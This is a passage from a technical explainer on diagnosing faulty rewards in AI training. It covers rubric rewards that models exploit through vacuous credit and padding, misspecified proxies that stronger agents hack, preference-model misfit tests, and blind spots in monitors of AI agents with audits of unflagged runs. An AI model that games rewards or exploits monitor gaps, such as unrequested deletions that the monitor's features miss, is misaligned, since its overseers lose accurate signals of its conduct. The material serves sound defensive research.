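The criteria are a likely explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 of them and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Another 8.6% rewarded the absence of faults, including 3.6% for being correct. During training, the answers nearly tripled in length. They met more of the presence criteria, up from 27.6% to 42.5%, but slightly fewer of the absence criteria, down from 51.6% to 49.6%.

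The fall in factual correctness may partly reflect longer answers. The judges' instructions tied this rating to the number of false claims, with the lowest mark for five or more, so a long answer can score worse than a short one even if the same share of its claims is false. Answers that met more of the presence criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed.

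The panel could still have blind spots, but its members matched medical and science experts about as well as experts usually match each other. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that they trained only once in each configuration and that their evidence about presence criteria is correlational, because they did not retrain the model with different criteria or weights.

### Changing only how the criteria combine

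The weighted sum could also cause a gap between judgments made with and without the criteria, even if the criteria are good. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an experiment that tests this by keeping the wording of every criterion and changing only how the reward combines the criteria.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small open-weight model, on medical prompts, with three runs for each version of the reward. They then measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text.

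| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group passes | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
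| Groups rewritten as short descriptions with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

When the reward was a weighted sum of the separate criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.1 points while coverage rose. Shorter answers and different weights made almost no difference. Grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 points, and using a single overall score recovered 10.7.

Grouping helps because it changes what the model gains from meeting one more criterion. In a weighted sum, raising the probability of meeting criterion i by a small amount raises the expected reward by that amount times the criterion's share of the weight, whatever else the answer contains. In a group that must pass as a whole, and assuming that the criteria are independent, the gain per unit of probability is

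(group's share of the weight) × (probability that all the other criteria in the group pass).

Suppose three criteria each carry a tenth of the total weight. If their scores are summed, raising the probability of passing one from 0 to 1 adds 0.1 to the expected reward. If they are grouped, so that the model gets 0.3 only when it passes all three, the same change to the third criterion adds 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.054 when the other two pass independently with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, and 0.243 when both probabilities are 0.9. The model therefore gains little from passing an easy criterion if it usually fails a hard one in the same group.

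However, most of the lost appropriateness did not come back. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to the sum across groups, which still lets a high score in one group make up for a low score in another. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a version with all the criteria merged into one group had nothing to add up and still reached only 36.9. That version did have a weaker training signal, though, since about two thirds of the sets of answers compared during training received identical rewards.

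Missing criteria seem to matter about as much as combining the criteria with a weighted sum. Adding one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 with the rewritten groups. Part of that gain is built in, because the new criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria check. Still, the results suggest that this rubric both combined its criteria poorly and left out an important one.

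The effect depends on the judge and the subject. Appropriateness fell by 8.2 points instead of 28.1 when scored by a judge from the same family as the training judge. In a separate comparison that used the same four general criteria for every subject, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, neither grouping the original criteria nor using one overall score recovered more than 3.2 points. A team therefore needs to repeat the comparison for each subject it trains on.

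### Editing answers before training

A designer can discover some of a reward's incentives without training anything. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in ways that imitated trained models, and recorded how the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | Rewritten groups |
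|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

The paraphrases changed nothing important but still moved the reward by about one point, so a change of that size means little. With the weighted sum, naming an item raised the reward by much more than that, while removing the key advice hardly lowered it. Grouping fixed only the first problem. One likely reason is that a group that already fails has no credit left to lose.

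### Credit for empty assurances

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) studies a fault in judges that it calls vacuous credit, where a judge gives credit to an answer that sounds responsible but lacks what the criterion requires. In the paper's example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge gives credit anyway.

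They measured the problem with a deletion test on 1,000 answers that a judge had accepted during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each answer. One lacked everything needed to meet a chosen criterion but kept the general statements, while the other lacked the general statements but kept the required content. Two training judges then scored the edited answers:

| Judge | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without the general statements |
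|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A reliable judge's figure in the first column would be near zero. The test depends on GPT-5.5 having removed all the required content, so a team repeating the test should have someone read a sample of the edits.

Even a few false credits can make GRPO reinforce an answer it should discourage. Suppose four answers to a prompt score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and the last score includes 0.2 of vacuous credit. That answer is above the average of 0.5, so training makes it more likely. Without that credit, it would score 0.4, below the corrected average of 0.45, and training would make it less likely.

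As a remedy, Fan and Yoon have the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest score becomes the credit for that criterion. Their full method also revises the criteria during training and adds other rewards. Removing the evidence checks, including a cap on unsupported claims elsewhere in the answer, lowered accuracy on the hardest HealthBench conversations by 1.22 points, but this is weak evidence because they trained each version only once.

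### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric allows a model to rely on the same shortcut throughout training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this harder by ignoring a random part of the rubric at each step. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stay comparable.

They tracked the effect by having the training judge and a stronger judge grade the same answers to new prompts every 20 steps. With the full rubric, scores from the stronger judge on hard HealthBench conversations peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while scores from the training judge kept rising to 72%. A constant bias in either judge would not make the scores move in opposite directions.

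Dropping about half of the criteria did not raise the peak, but it slowed the decline. Between steps 400 and 600, the stronger judge's average score in medicine was 30.1% with dropping and 28.2% without it. In science, it was 57.4% with dropping and 50.4% without it. The reward on the medical training prompts was about 98% either way, so the difference would not have been visible from that reward alone. In a medical test of several dropout rates, dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping nothing.

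Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria measure the same thing and the method drops each independently with a 50% chance, it drops all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similarly worded criteria together, and reported gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over dropping them separately.

Those gains are uncertain. In the one setting where the researchers trained each version twice, the two runs that dropped criteria separately scored 23.1% and 26.2%. That 3.1-point difference is larger than any gain from dropping similar criteria together and larger than the 1.9-point medical gain above, but smaller than the 7-point gain in science. Random dropping also cannot add a criterion that nobody wrote, so it cannot replace judging answers without the rubric.

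### Why a stronger model needs a new check

A reward can work well for a weak model and fail for a stronger one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) showed this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, before rubric rewards became common. They built nine faulty rewards for simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. The simulations let them compare the proxy reward used in training with the true reward the designer wanted. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

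In one simulation, cars had to merge onto a highway. The true reward depended on average commute time, but the proxy used average speed. Small neural networks let the car they controlled merge. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which left its passengers stuck but kept the average speed high because most cars were on the highway. This change was abrupt, so it was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

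The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them. Four of the faulty rewards had the right parts with the wrong weights, and the true reward fell in only one of these cases. The other five measured the wrong quantity, left something out or covered too small an area, and the true reward fell in four of these. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but here structural errors lowered the true reward more often than wrong weights did.

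The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, including some where the agent exploited the proxy, so good agreement on ordinary behaviour did not rule out the problem. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent, but every detector they reported had an AUC below 60% (chance is 50%) on at least one task.

Greater capability does not always make reward hacking worse. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their weak-judge medical experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Much as with the 7-billion-parameter model, the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger models earned more reward from the panel but were no less prone to collecting false credit.

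### An order of checks

It makes sense to start with checks that need no training and to test the judge early, because its mistakes affect the results of most later checks.

1. Sort the criteria by what they reward and add up the weights. If nearly all the weight is on including things, consider adding criteria for false claims, padding and irrelevant material.
2. Compare the judge with experts, criterion by criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues used 100 prompts in each subject, which gave about 3,200 verdicts. Count false credits separately from missed ones, since training exploits the false credits. Then run the deletion test.
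3. Edit ordinary answers by removing the key advice, adding something harmful or naming items without explaining them. Compare each change in reward with the effect of a paraphrase.
4. Try to write answers that meet every criterion but are still bad. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate this with one language model that writes such answers, another that confirms the defect and a third that repairs the rubric. One of their examples correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, which the original rubric did not check. On pairs of answers with a known better one, the repaired rubrics chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. When the attacking model did not write out full answers, the figure was only 71.7%.
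5. Test the sum with pairs of answers that have the same reward, where only one of them fails a critical criterion. The two answers about the baby's fever are such a pair. If experts who have not seen the rubric consistently prefer one answer, the sum is wrong or a criterion is missing.
6. During training, have a stronger panel grade answers to a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals, and save the model each time. Track the exploitation rate and the panel's reward, and consider stopping when the panel's reward peaks.
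7. Have experts compare the saved models with the untrained one without seeing the criteria. Include the model that the panel scored highest, because the panel's reward uses the same rubric and can miss the same omissions. With 50 pairs, a preference of 78% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is enough to detect a reversal as large as the one in medicine.
8. Repeat the checks whenever the model, the judge or the subject changes, or when training runs longer than before.

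## Checking a reward inferred from people's choices

Instead of writing criteria by hand, a designer can infer a reward from people's choices. Chatbot developers usually show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Robots can similarly learn a reward from demonstrations, where a person guides the robot's arm, and from corrections, where a person pushes it.

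An inferred reward still depends on structure that the designer chose. Its features have to cover whatever influences people's choices, and a single scale has to explain those choices. The usual form of the single scale is the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))],

where r is the score. In terms of log odds, this is simply

log odds of a over b = r(a) − r(b).

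A score difference of 0.4 means people choose the higher-scoring answer 60% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Designers usually fit the scores by maximum likelihood.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the model from random variation in how good each answer seems. The difference between two answers' apparent quality must follow a logistic distribution with a scale of 1 for every pair. The model therefore assumes that people judge all pairs equally reliably, whether the answers differ by an obvious typo or a factual error that is hard to spot.

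### Inferring β together with the weights

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a check for missing features. In their main example, a robot arm carries a cup from a shelf to a table with a laptop on it. The reward has three features: how efficiently the arm moves, how far the cup is from the table, and how close it comes to the laptop. If Φ(x) contains the feature totals for a path x, and θ contains their weights, the path costs θ·Φ(x). The model assumes that a person demonstrates path x with probability

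P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(x′)), with the sum over all possible paths x′.

β measures how closely the person's choices follow these costs. The person picks at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the path with the lowest cost when β is very high. With only two paths, this is the Bradley–Terry model with r = −β θ·Φ.

Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues infer β together with θ and call it situational confidence. They fix the length of θ at 1, because doubling θ and halving β would give the same probabilities.

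Suppose there are only three paths. The low path stays close to the table, so its penalty is 0 if only the table matters and 1 if only the laptop matters. The wide path goes around the laptop, so its penalties in those two cases are 1 and 0. The third path keeps the cup away from the person's body. Distance from the body is not one of the features, and this path's penalty is 1 in both cases.

| Path the person chooses | What the weights count | Probability at β = 0 | At β = 1 | At β = 3 |
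|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Table only | 33% | 58% | 91% |
| Low | Laptop only | 33% | 21% | 5% |
| Away from the body | Table only | 33% | 21% | 5% |
| Away from the body | Laptop only | 33% | 21% | 5% |

If the person chooses the low path, a high β with all the weight on the table explains the choice well. If the person keeps the cup away from their body, any β above zero makes that choice less likely than it would be if they picked at random, and mixing the two weights doesn't help. The best estimate of β is then zero under every hypothesis, which is a sign that none of them fits.

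The real system compared each demonstration with 1,500 sampled paths, using 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Only relative values of β are meaningful, so Bobu and colleagues suggest using a few simulated demonstrations to set the alarm threshold.

The method was tested on 12 people. When they were told to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and put the weight on the correct feature. When they were told to keep the cup away from the body, the probability spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β, as it should when a feature is missing.

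### A user study with corrections

Corrections require a faster calculation, because the robot has to respond while the person is still pushing. Bobu and colleagues use the estimate

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)],

where u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the assumed cost of effort. If the person pushes the cup straight down, the push is an efficient way to reduce its distance from the table, so β̂ is high. If the person is trying to turn the cup upright, the push may also change that distance, but inefficiently, so β̂ is low. The robot then leaves its weights almost unchanged.

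In the user study, 12 participants corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot's features did not include the feature that participants had to correct. Each participant used both the new method and an ordinary one with a fixed β, without knowing how either worked.

When the feature was missing, estimating β brought the robot's path closer to the intended one (p = 0.001) and made the weights move about less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, estimating β made no significant difference to either measure (p = 0.999 and p = 0.16), although a study of this size could miss a small difference. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate it as significantly better at completing the task. A low β stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson but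 gives it no information about what the person wanted.

### When misfit passes for noise

Bobu and colleagues think the biggest limitation of their method is that a wrong set of features can still explain a person's behaviour fairly well, so the misfit looks like slight noise. In one test, participants again kept the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position. Some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that those participants cared about the laptop. Other participants ignored the laptop, and combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence again.

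The problem is worse for flexible reward models such as neural networks, because some setting of the network's weights can explain almost any single choice. Bobu and colleagues propose using more data from more varied situations, since a wrong hypothesis is less likely to explain all of it.

Repeating the same situation can also help distinguish noise from a missing feature, which pushes choices in the same direction each time. If a reward model gives two answers nearly equal scores but 18 of 20 people choose the same one, noise is not a plausible explanation.

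β can also be low when the model includes the right features. In one task, participants had to keep the cup close to the table, and distance from the table was a feature in the model. Most participants lowered the cup gradually, but the best path under the model drops to the table at once. Individual demonstrations therefore looked poor, and the right weights were clear only when all 12 were combined. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish missing features from a wrong model of how people choose.

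### Teaching the missing feature

Once β has revealed a gap, the next step is to fill it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, turn a low β into a request for help:

1. The person corrects the robot, and the robot estimates β.
2. If β is above a threshold, the robot updates its weights as usual.
3. If β is below the threshold, the robot asks for several feature traces. In a feature trace, the person moves the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away.
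4. A small neural network learns a feature whose value falls along each trace.
5. The robot adds the feature with a weight of zero, then uses the original correction to update that weight.

Every earlier position in a trace should have a higher value than every later one, so a trace of ten positions gives 45 comparisons, and ten such traces give 450. The network learns from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to positions instead of answers.

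In experiments with a real arm and a simulated one, this method produced rewards that worked better in new situations than rewards learned from full demonstrations, and it needed much less human input. The method relies on the person knowing what they were trying to correct. Training on positions and orientations together was surprisingly difficult because the network picked up accidental correlations, so the reported results use one or the other.

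A designer could try something similar with text. If graders object to invented sources, the designer could show them versions of one answer with five, three, one and no invented sources, and train a model to learn the feature from that order.

### Options the person never considered

A reward inferred from behaviour also depends on an assumption about what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer a preference for flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Checking β would not reveal the error, because those preferences explain the purchase perfectly.

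In simulations with randomly chosen sets of options, the median loss of performance from being wrong about which options the person had was zero, but a few losses were very large. In the worst case, the person's choice was the worst, under the true reward, of the options the program assumed they had, so the program learned the opposite of what the person wanted. This is mainly a danger with demonstrations and corrections, because when people compare two answers, the designer knows which options they had.

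### Hidden context and the Borda count

The missing-feature problem also arises when a model learns from people's comparisons of answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences people's judgements but isn't available to the model trained on those judgements. It can be the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator followed, or a brief lapse of attention.

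They describe a chatbot that advises students on university admissions and sometimes mentions the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes. For them, an answer is worth 1 without the grant information and 0.9 with it. For the others, it is worth 0 without the information and 1 with it. The average value is 0.92 with the information and 0.80 without it. But users' choices show only which answer they prefer, not how much it matters to them, and 80% choose the answer without the information. The fitted score of that answer is therefore higher by ln 4, or about 1.4.

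Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average probability of beating each of the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward function that can take any value for each option.

An example shows how surprising this ranking can be. Answer A is short, B is long, and C is long and contains an error. Sixty per cent of people want a short answer, so A beats both B and C 60% of the time. B beats C 88% of the time because some people miss the error. The Borda counts are 0.60 for A, 0.64 for B and 0.26 for C. If each pair is equally common in the data, the fitted scores are 0.98, 1.11 and 0:

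| Comparison | Observed rate | Observed log odds | Fitted score difference | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 0.4 | −0.12 | 47% |
| B over C | 88% | 2.0 | 1.11 | 75% |
| A over C | 60% | 0.4 | 0.98 | 73% |

The reward model puts B first, although most people prefer A to either alternative. Without C in the data, it would put A first.

The fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons, however many, can recover the ranking by average value for every population.

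### Distributional preference learning

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues replace each answer's single score with a distribution of scores. In the simpler version, each answer has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²) ),

where Φ is now the cumulative normal distribution. The categorical version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. A wide distribution means that people's judgements of the answer depend on something the model cannot see.

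An overall measure follows from the variances:

r² = Var(μ) / [Var(μ) + average σ²].

If the mean scores of different answers have a variance of 4, and the average variance within an answer is 1, r² is 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is the share of variation that the method attributes to hidden context.

They tested this on a public dataset in which half of the comparisons reward helpful and honest answers and the other half reward harmless ones. The reward model doesn't know which instructions applied to which comparison, so the instructions are hidden context. The results were:

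| Training data | r², normal version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture but gave very different values for the same data. One version gave an r² of 0.53 for the mixed data, while the other gave 0.53 for the harmlessness data alone, so it is safest to compare r² between datasets using the same version. Ordinary carelessness also lowers r², because the method counts it as hidden context. The method also makes a structural assumption of its own, that the scores of the two answers are independent, even though the same person judges both under the same instructions.

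The cost of mixing the data appeared on adversarial prompts, which try to make a chatbot give a harmful response. For each prompt, the reward models scored a harmful and a safe response:

| Reward model | Training data | Accuracy on helpfulness | Prefers the harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Standard | Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |
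| Categorical | Both | 66.2% | 32.1% |
| Categorical, low quantile | Both | 66.2% | 13.4% |

A team that looked only at helpfulness accuracy would see a modest drop from 72.6% to 68.2% after mixing the data, and would not learn that the model prefers a quarter of the harmful responses. The last row scores each response by the 1% quantile of its distribution, so a response scores badly if it might be very bad by some standard. This scoring more than halved the categorical model's failures without changing its accuracy. Compared with the standard model, failures fall from 25.1% to 13.4%, and accuracy is two points lower.

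These percentages come from adversarial prompts published in 2023. They apply only to reward models, since the researchers did not train a chatbot with those models. The dataset was also an easy case for the method, because its two halves had openly different aims.

The theoretical results have held up better than the numerical ones probably will. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves the Borda result without the original proof's penalty on large scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) strengthens the impossibility result by showing that every RLHF algorithm estimates average reward arbitrarily badly for some populations. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds the practical qualification that an answer's Borda count depends on which other answers the designer draws for comparison, and that real reward models only approximate the Borda rule because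 they see few comparisons and have to generalise across prompts.

### The cycle test

A single scale requires the odds to multiply across pairs, so the log odds around any loop of options must add up to zero. For three answers,

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

In July 2026, Xing proved that the converse holds when comparisons connect all the options. If the log odds sum to zero around every loop, some set of scores fits them all exactly.

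For the three answers above, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.4, 2.0 and −0.4, which add up to 2.0 instead of zero. With n comparisons of a pair and a preference rate p, the variance of the estimated log odds is about 1/[np(1 − p)]. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the sum has a standard error of

√(1/24 + 1/10.5 + 1/24) = 0.42,

so it is 4.7 standard errors from zero and a single scale is clearly wrong.

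The same rates appear in Xing's work with a different explanation, in which A is the best answer and C the worst, but people notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other differences. A nonzero sum therefore rules out the single scale without revealing the cause, and more votes of the same kind would not reveal it either. Recording who made each choice can help, because if the sum is near zero within each group of annotators but not when all their choices are pooled, differences between the groups are the likely cause.

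The designer usually has to collect repeated comparisons for this test. They could take three answers to each of 30 prompts and ask 20 people to compare each pair, which gives 1,800 judgements. For each prompt, the designer sums the log odds for the three pairs, squares the sum and divides the square by the sum's variance. They then add the results across prompts and compare the total with a chi-squared distribution with 30 degrees of freedom. If the sums are typically about 1 or −1, the chance of detecting that they differ from zero is well over 90%.

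When many loops overlap, it is easier to split all the log odds into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic remainder. In the three-answer example, the remainder accounts for 31% of the squared log odds.

Xing calculated this share for Chatbot Arena, using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models, and got 4.2%. Random variation in the votes also produces a cyclic remainder, so Xing simulated votes from the fitted Bradley–Terry model 2,000 times. The simulated share averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of simulations. The votes are therefore evidence against a single scale, but the misfit is small. After correction for noise, the best single scale loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote.

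The evidence also depends on choices in the analysis. Xing left out ties, which were 31% of all votes, and counting them as half a win for each side raises the p-value from 0.008 to 0.06. Pooling different prompts and voters can create cycles by itself. The analysis covers only the pairs of models that the site chose to compare.

### Testing whether the options can be ranked at all

Options that fail the cycle test may still have a clear order. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, set out three grades of consistency, known as stochastic transitivity. Suppose people choose A over B and B over C at least half the time. The preferences are then

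- weakly transitive if people choose A over C at least half the time;
- moderately transitive if they do so at least as often as the smaller of the other two rates;
- strongly transitive if they do so at least as often as the larger of the two.

The Bradley–Terry model requires strong transitivity. The three answers, with rates of 60%, 88% and 60%, are only moderately transitive. Their natural order is A, B, C, but the fitted scores rank them incorrectly.

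Weak transitivity guarantees that the options can be ranked, possibly with ties. Traditional tests assume that it holds and look for evidence against it, so a study with too little data will pass. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, September 2026) uses the opposite null hypothesis, that weak transitivity fails, so rejecting it is evidence that the options can be ranked.

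The statistic measures how far the data are from the nearest cycle:

1. For each set of three options, write down the rates around the loop. In the example, these are 60% for A over B, 88% for B over C and 40% for C over A.
2. Preferences that run in a cycle have all three rates at 50% or above, or all three at 50% or below. For each case, find the rates on the wrong side.
3. For each of those rates, calculate 2n[x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x))], where x is the rate and n is the number of comparisons per pair. Add up the results for each case and keep the smaller total.
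4. Take the smallest total across all sets of three options. This is the test statistic T.

With 100 comparisons per pair, only the 40% has to change in the first case, which gives 4.03. In the second, both the 60% and the 88% have to change, which gives about 69. T is the smaller value, 4.03, which is just below the 5% threshold of 4.23, so the data don't quite establish that the answers have an order. With 200 comparisons per pair and the same rates, T would be 8.05, above even the 1% threshold of 7.29.

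These thresholds come from large-sample theory and are the same for any number of options. In Toyoda's simulations, with 3 to 15 options and 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, the false-alarm rate stayed close to 5% even in the hardest case. But one set of three nearly equal options can keep T low, so a low T is not evidence of a cycle.

The test also requires the same number of comparisons for every pair. With 15 options, 100 comparisons per pair means 10,500 judgements, which is realistic for a small leaderboard but not for the data used to train most reward models.

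Okahara and colleagues offer a Bayesian alternative for uneven data. Their model gives each pair a ranking part and a cyclic part, and a prior shrinks the cyclic part towards zero unless the data support it. Its output includes the posterior probability of each grade of transitivity. The model can also attribute part of a cycle to recorded facts about a pair, such as a difference in length. So far they have applied it to simulated data and two animal dominance datasets. With few comparisons, the results will depend heavily on the prior.

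### What the fitted scale means when the tests fail

When no single scale fits people's preferences, fitting a Bradley–Terry model still returns the closest approximation it can to the real preference rates. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this approximation weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the scores depend on which pairs were sampled as well as on people's preferences.

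In the three-answer example, B ranks first if all pairs are equally common. If A and B appear together more than about 1.4 times as often as each of the other pairs, A ranks first, even though people's preferences are the same. A designer can check existing data for this problem by refitting the scores with different weights on the pairs. If the difference between two answers' scores changes sign when the weights change, it should not guide training.

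Adding features to a reward can make people's choices harder to fit on a single scale. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which answer 1 beats answer 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each two thirds of the time. A reward with only one feature cannot distinguish answer 1 from answer 3, so it predicts an even split between them, when answer 1 actually wins 33% of the time. A second feature separates all three answers, but the log odds around the loop then sum to 3 ln 2, or about 2.1. Any set of scores would make that sum zero, so none can fit all three rates.

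The loss of fit has two parts, the information that the features discard and the disagreement that a single scale cannot represent. Under mild conditions, richer features reduce a lower bound on the first part and raise a lower bound on the second. In principle, a reward model could ignore the extra features and fit no worse than before. In experiments with jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, however, the total loss was often smallest with an intermediate number of features. A designer who adds a feature because β or r² was low should therefore repeat the cycle test.

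## Checking the features a monitor looks at

A monitor that looks only at the commands an AI agent runs and the files it opens relies on those features being sufficient.

If the agent deletes a folder of old reports, that is harmless if the user asked for it but harmful if the user only wanted a summary. The commands and files can be the same in both cases, and a monitor that uses only those as features must then treat both runs the same, whatever its weights and threshold.

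### Why the monitor's own test set cannot show what is missing

To test the monitor, the designer lists the kinds of harm it should catch, such as leaked passwords and unapproved software, and collects 100 examples. The monitor catches 90 of them. But the designer chose the features with the same list in mind, so the test doesn't measure how well the monitor catches harm that is not on the list.

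Suppose 149 runs in a month of real use are harmful. A hundred are of the listed kinds, and the monitor catches 90 of these. The other 49 are unrequested deletions and other harm that the features don't record, and the monitor catches none of them. Its overall catch rate is 90/149, or about 60%. The test set's figure of 90% is correct for the listed kinds, and adding more examples of those kinds to the test set would only make that figure more precise.

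Designers also tend to choose categories that are easy to compute. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) looked at how developers divided their test data in 20 popular text projects on a site for sharing evaluation results. They found 17 criteria, such as text length and question type, and nearly all came from existing labels or simple programs. Whether a user asked for a deletion is much harder to compute, because it depends on the meaning of the conversation.

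### Auditing unflagged runs at random

To find out how much harm a monitor misses, reviewers have to read some of the runs it did not flag. Suppose it flags 200 of 10,000 runs, and reviewers find that 90 of these are harmful. They then read the full records of 500 runs, drawn at random from the other 9,800, and find 3 harmful ones. This gives

estimated number missed = 9,800 × 3/500 ≈ 59,

estimated catch rate = 90/(90 + 59) ≈ 60%.

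The estimate is rough because it rests on only three cases. The exact 95% confidence interval for 3 in 500 is 0.12% to 1.74%, which means between 12 and 171 missed runs and a catch rate between about 34% and 88%. That range still excludes the test set's 90%. If the catch rate were 90%, only 10 of the unflagged runs would be harmful, and a sample of 500 would include three or more of them about 1.2% of the time.

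A larger audit narrows the range. If reviewers found 12 harmful runs in 2,000, the estimate would still be 60%, but with an interval of about 47% to 75%. Even if they found no harm in 500 runs, the 9,800 could still include nearly 60 harmful runs, and the catch rate could still be as low as about 60%.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they notice only half of the harmful runs among those the monitor didn't flag, the estimated number it missed doubles to about 118 and its catch rate drops to 43%. Mixing flagged and unflagged runs helps keep reviewers from knowing which kind they are reading, and planting some known harmful runs helps measure how many they overlook.

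Reviewers get more examples to learn from when they read more of the suspicious runs. Suppose a language model reads all 9,800 records and picks out the 800 that look most worrying. Reviewers then read 300 of these and 200 of the remaining 9,000. Each harmful run they find among the 800 represents about 2.7 runs (800/300), and each one they find among the 9,000 represents 45 (9,000/200).

If they find 15 in the suspicious group and none elsewhere, the estimate is 40 missed runs. However, 200 clean runs are consistent with up to about 130 harmful ones among the 9,000. This design is therefore better than a simple random sample for finding examples, but often worse for estimating the total.

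### Testing whether the features are sufficient

An audit measures how much harm a monitor misses, but not why. Missed runs could mean that a feature is missing, or just that the threshold is too high. A sufficiency test checks for missing features by asking whether the full record predicts harm better than the monitor's features alone:

1. Take runs that reviewers have labelled as harmful or harmless, and split them at random into two halves.
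2. On one half, fit two models that predict the probability of harm. One uses only the monitor's features. The other also uses the rest of the record, for example through a score from a language model that has read the whole transcript.
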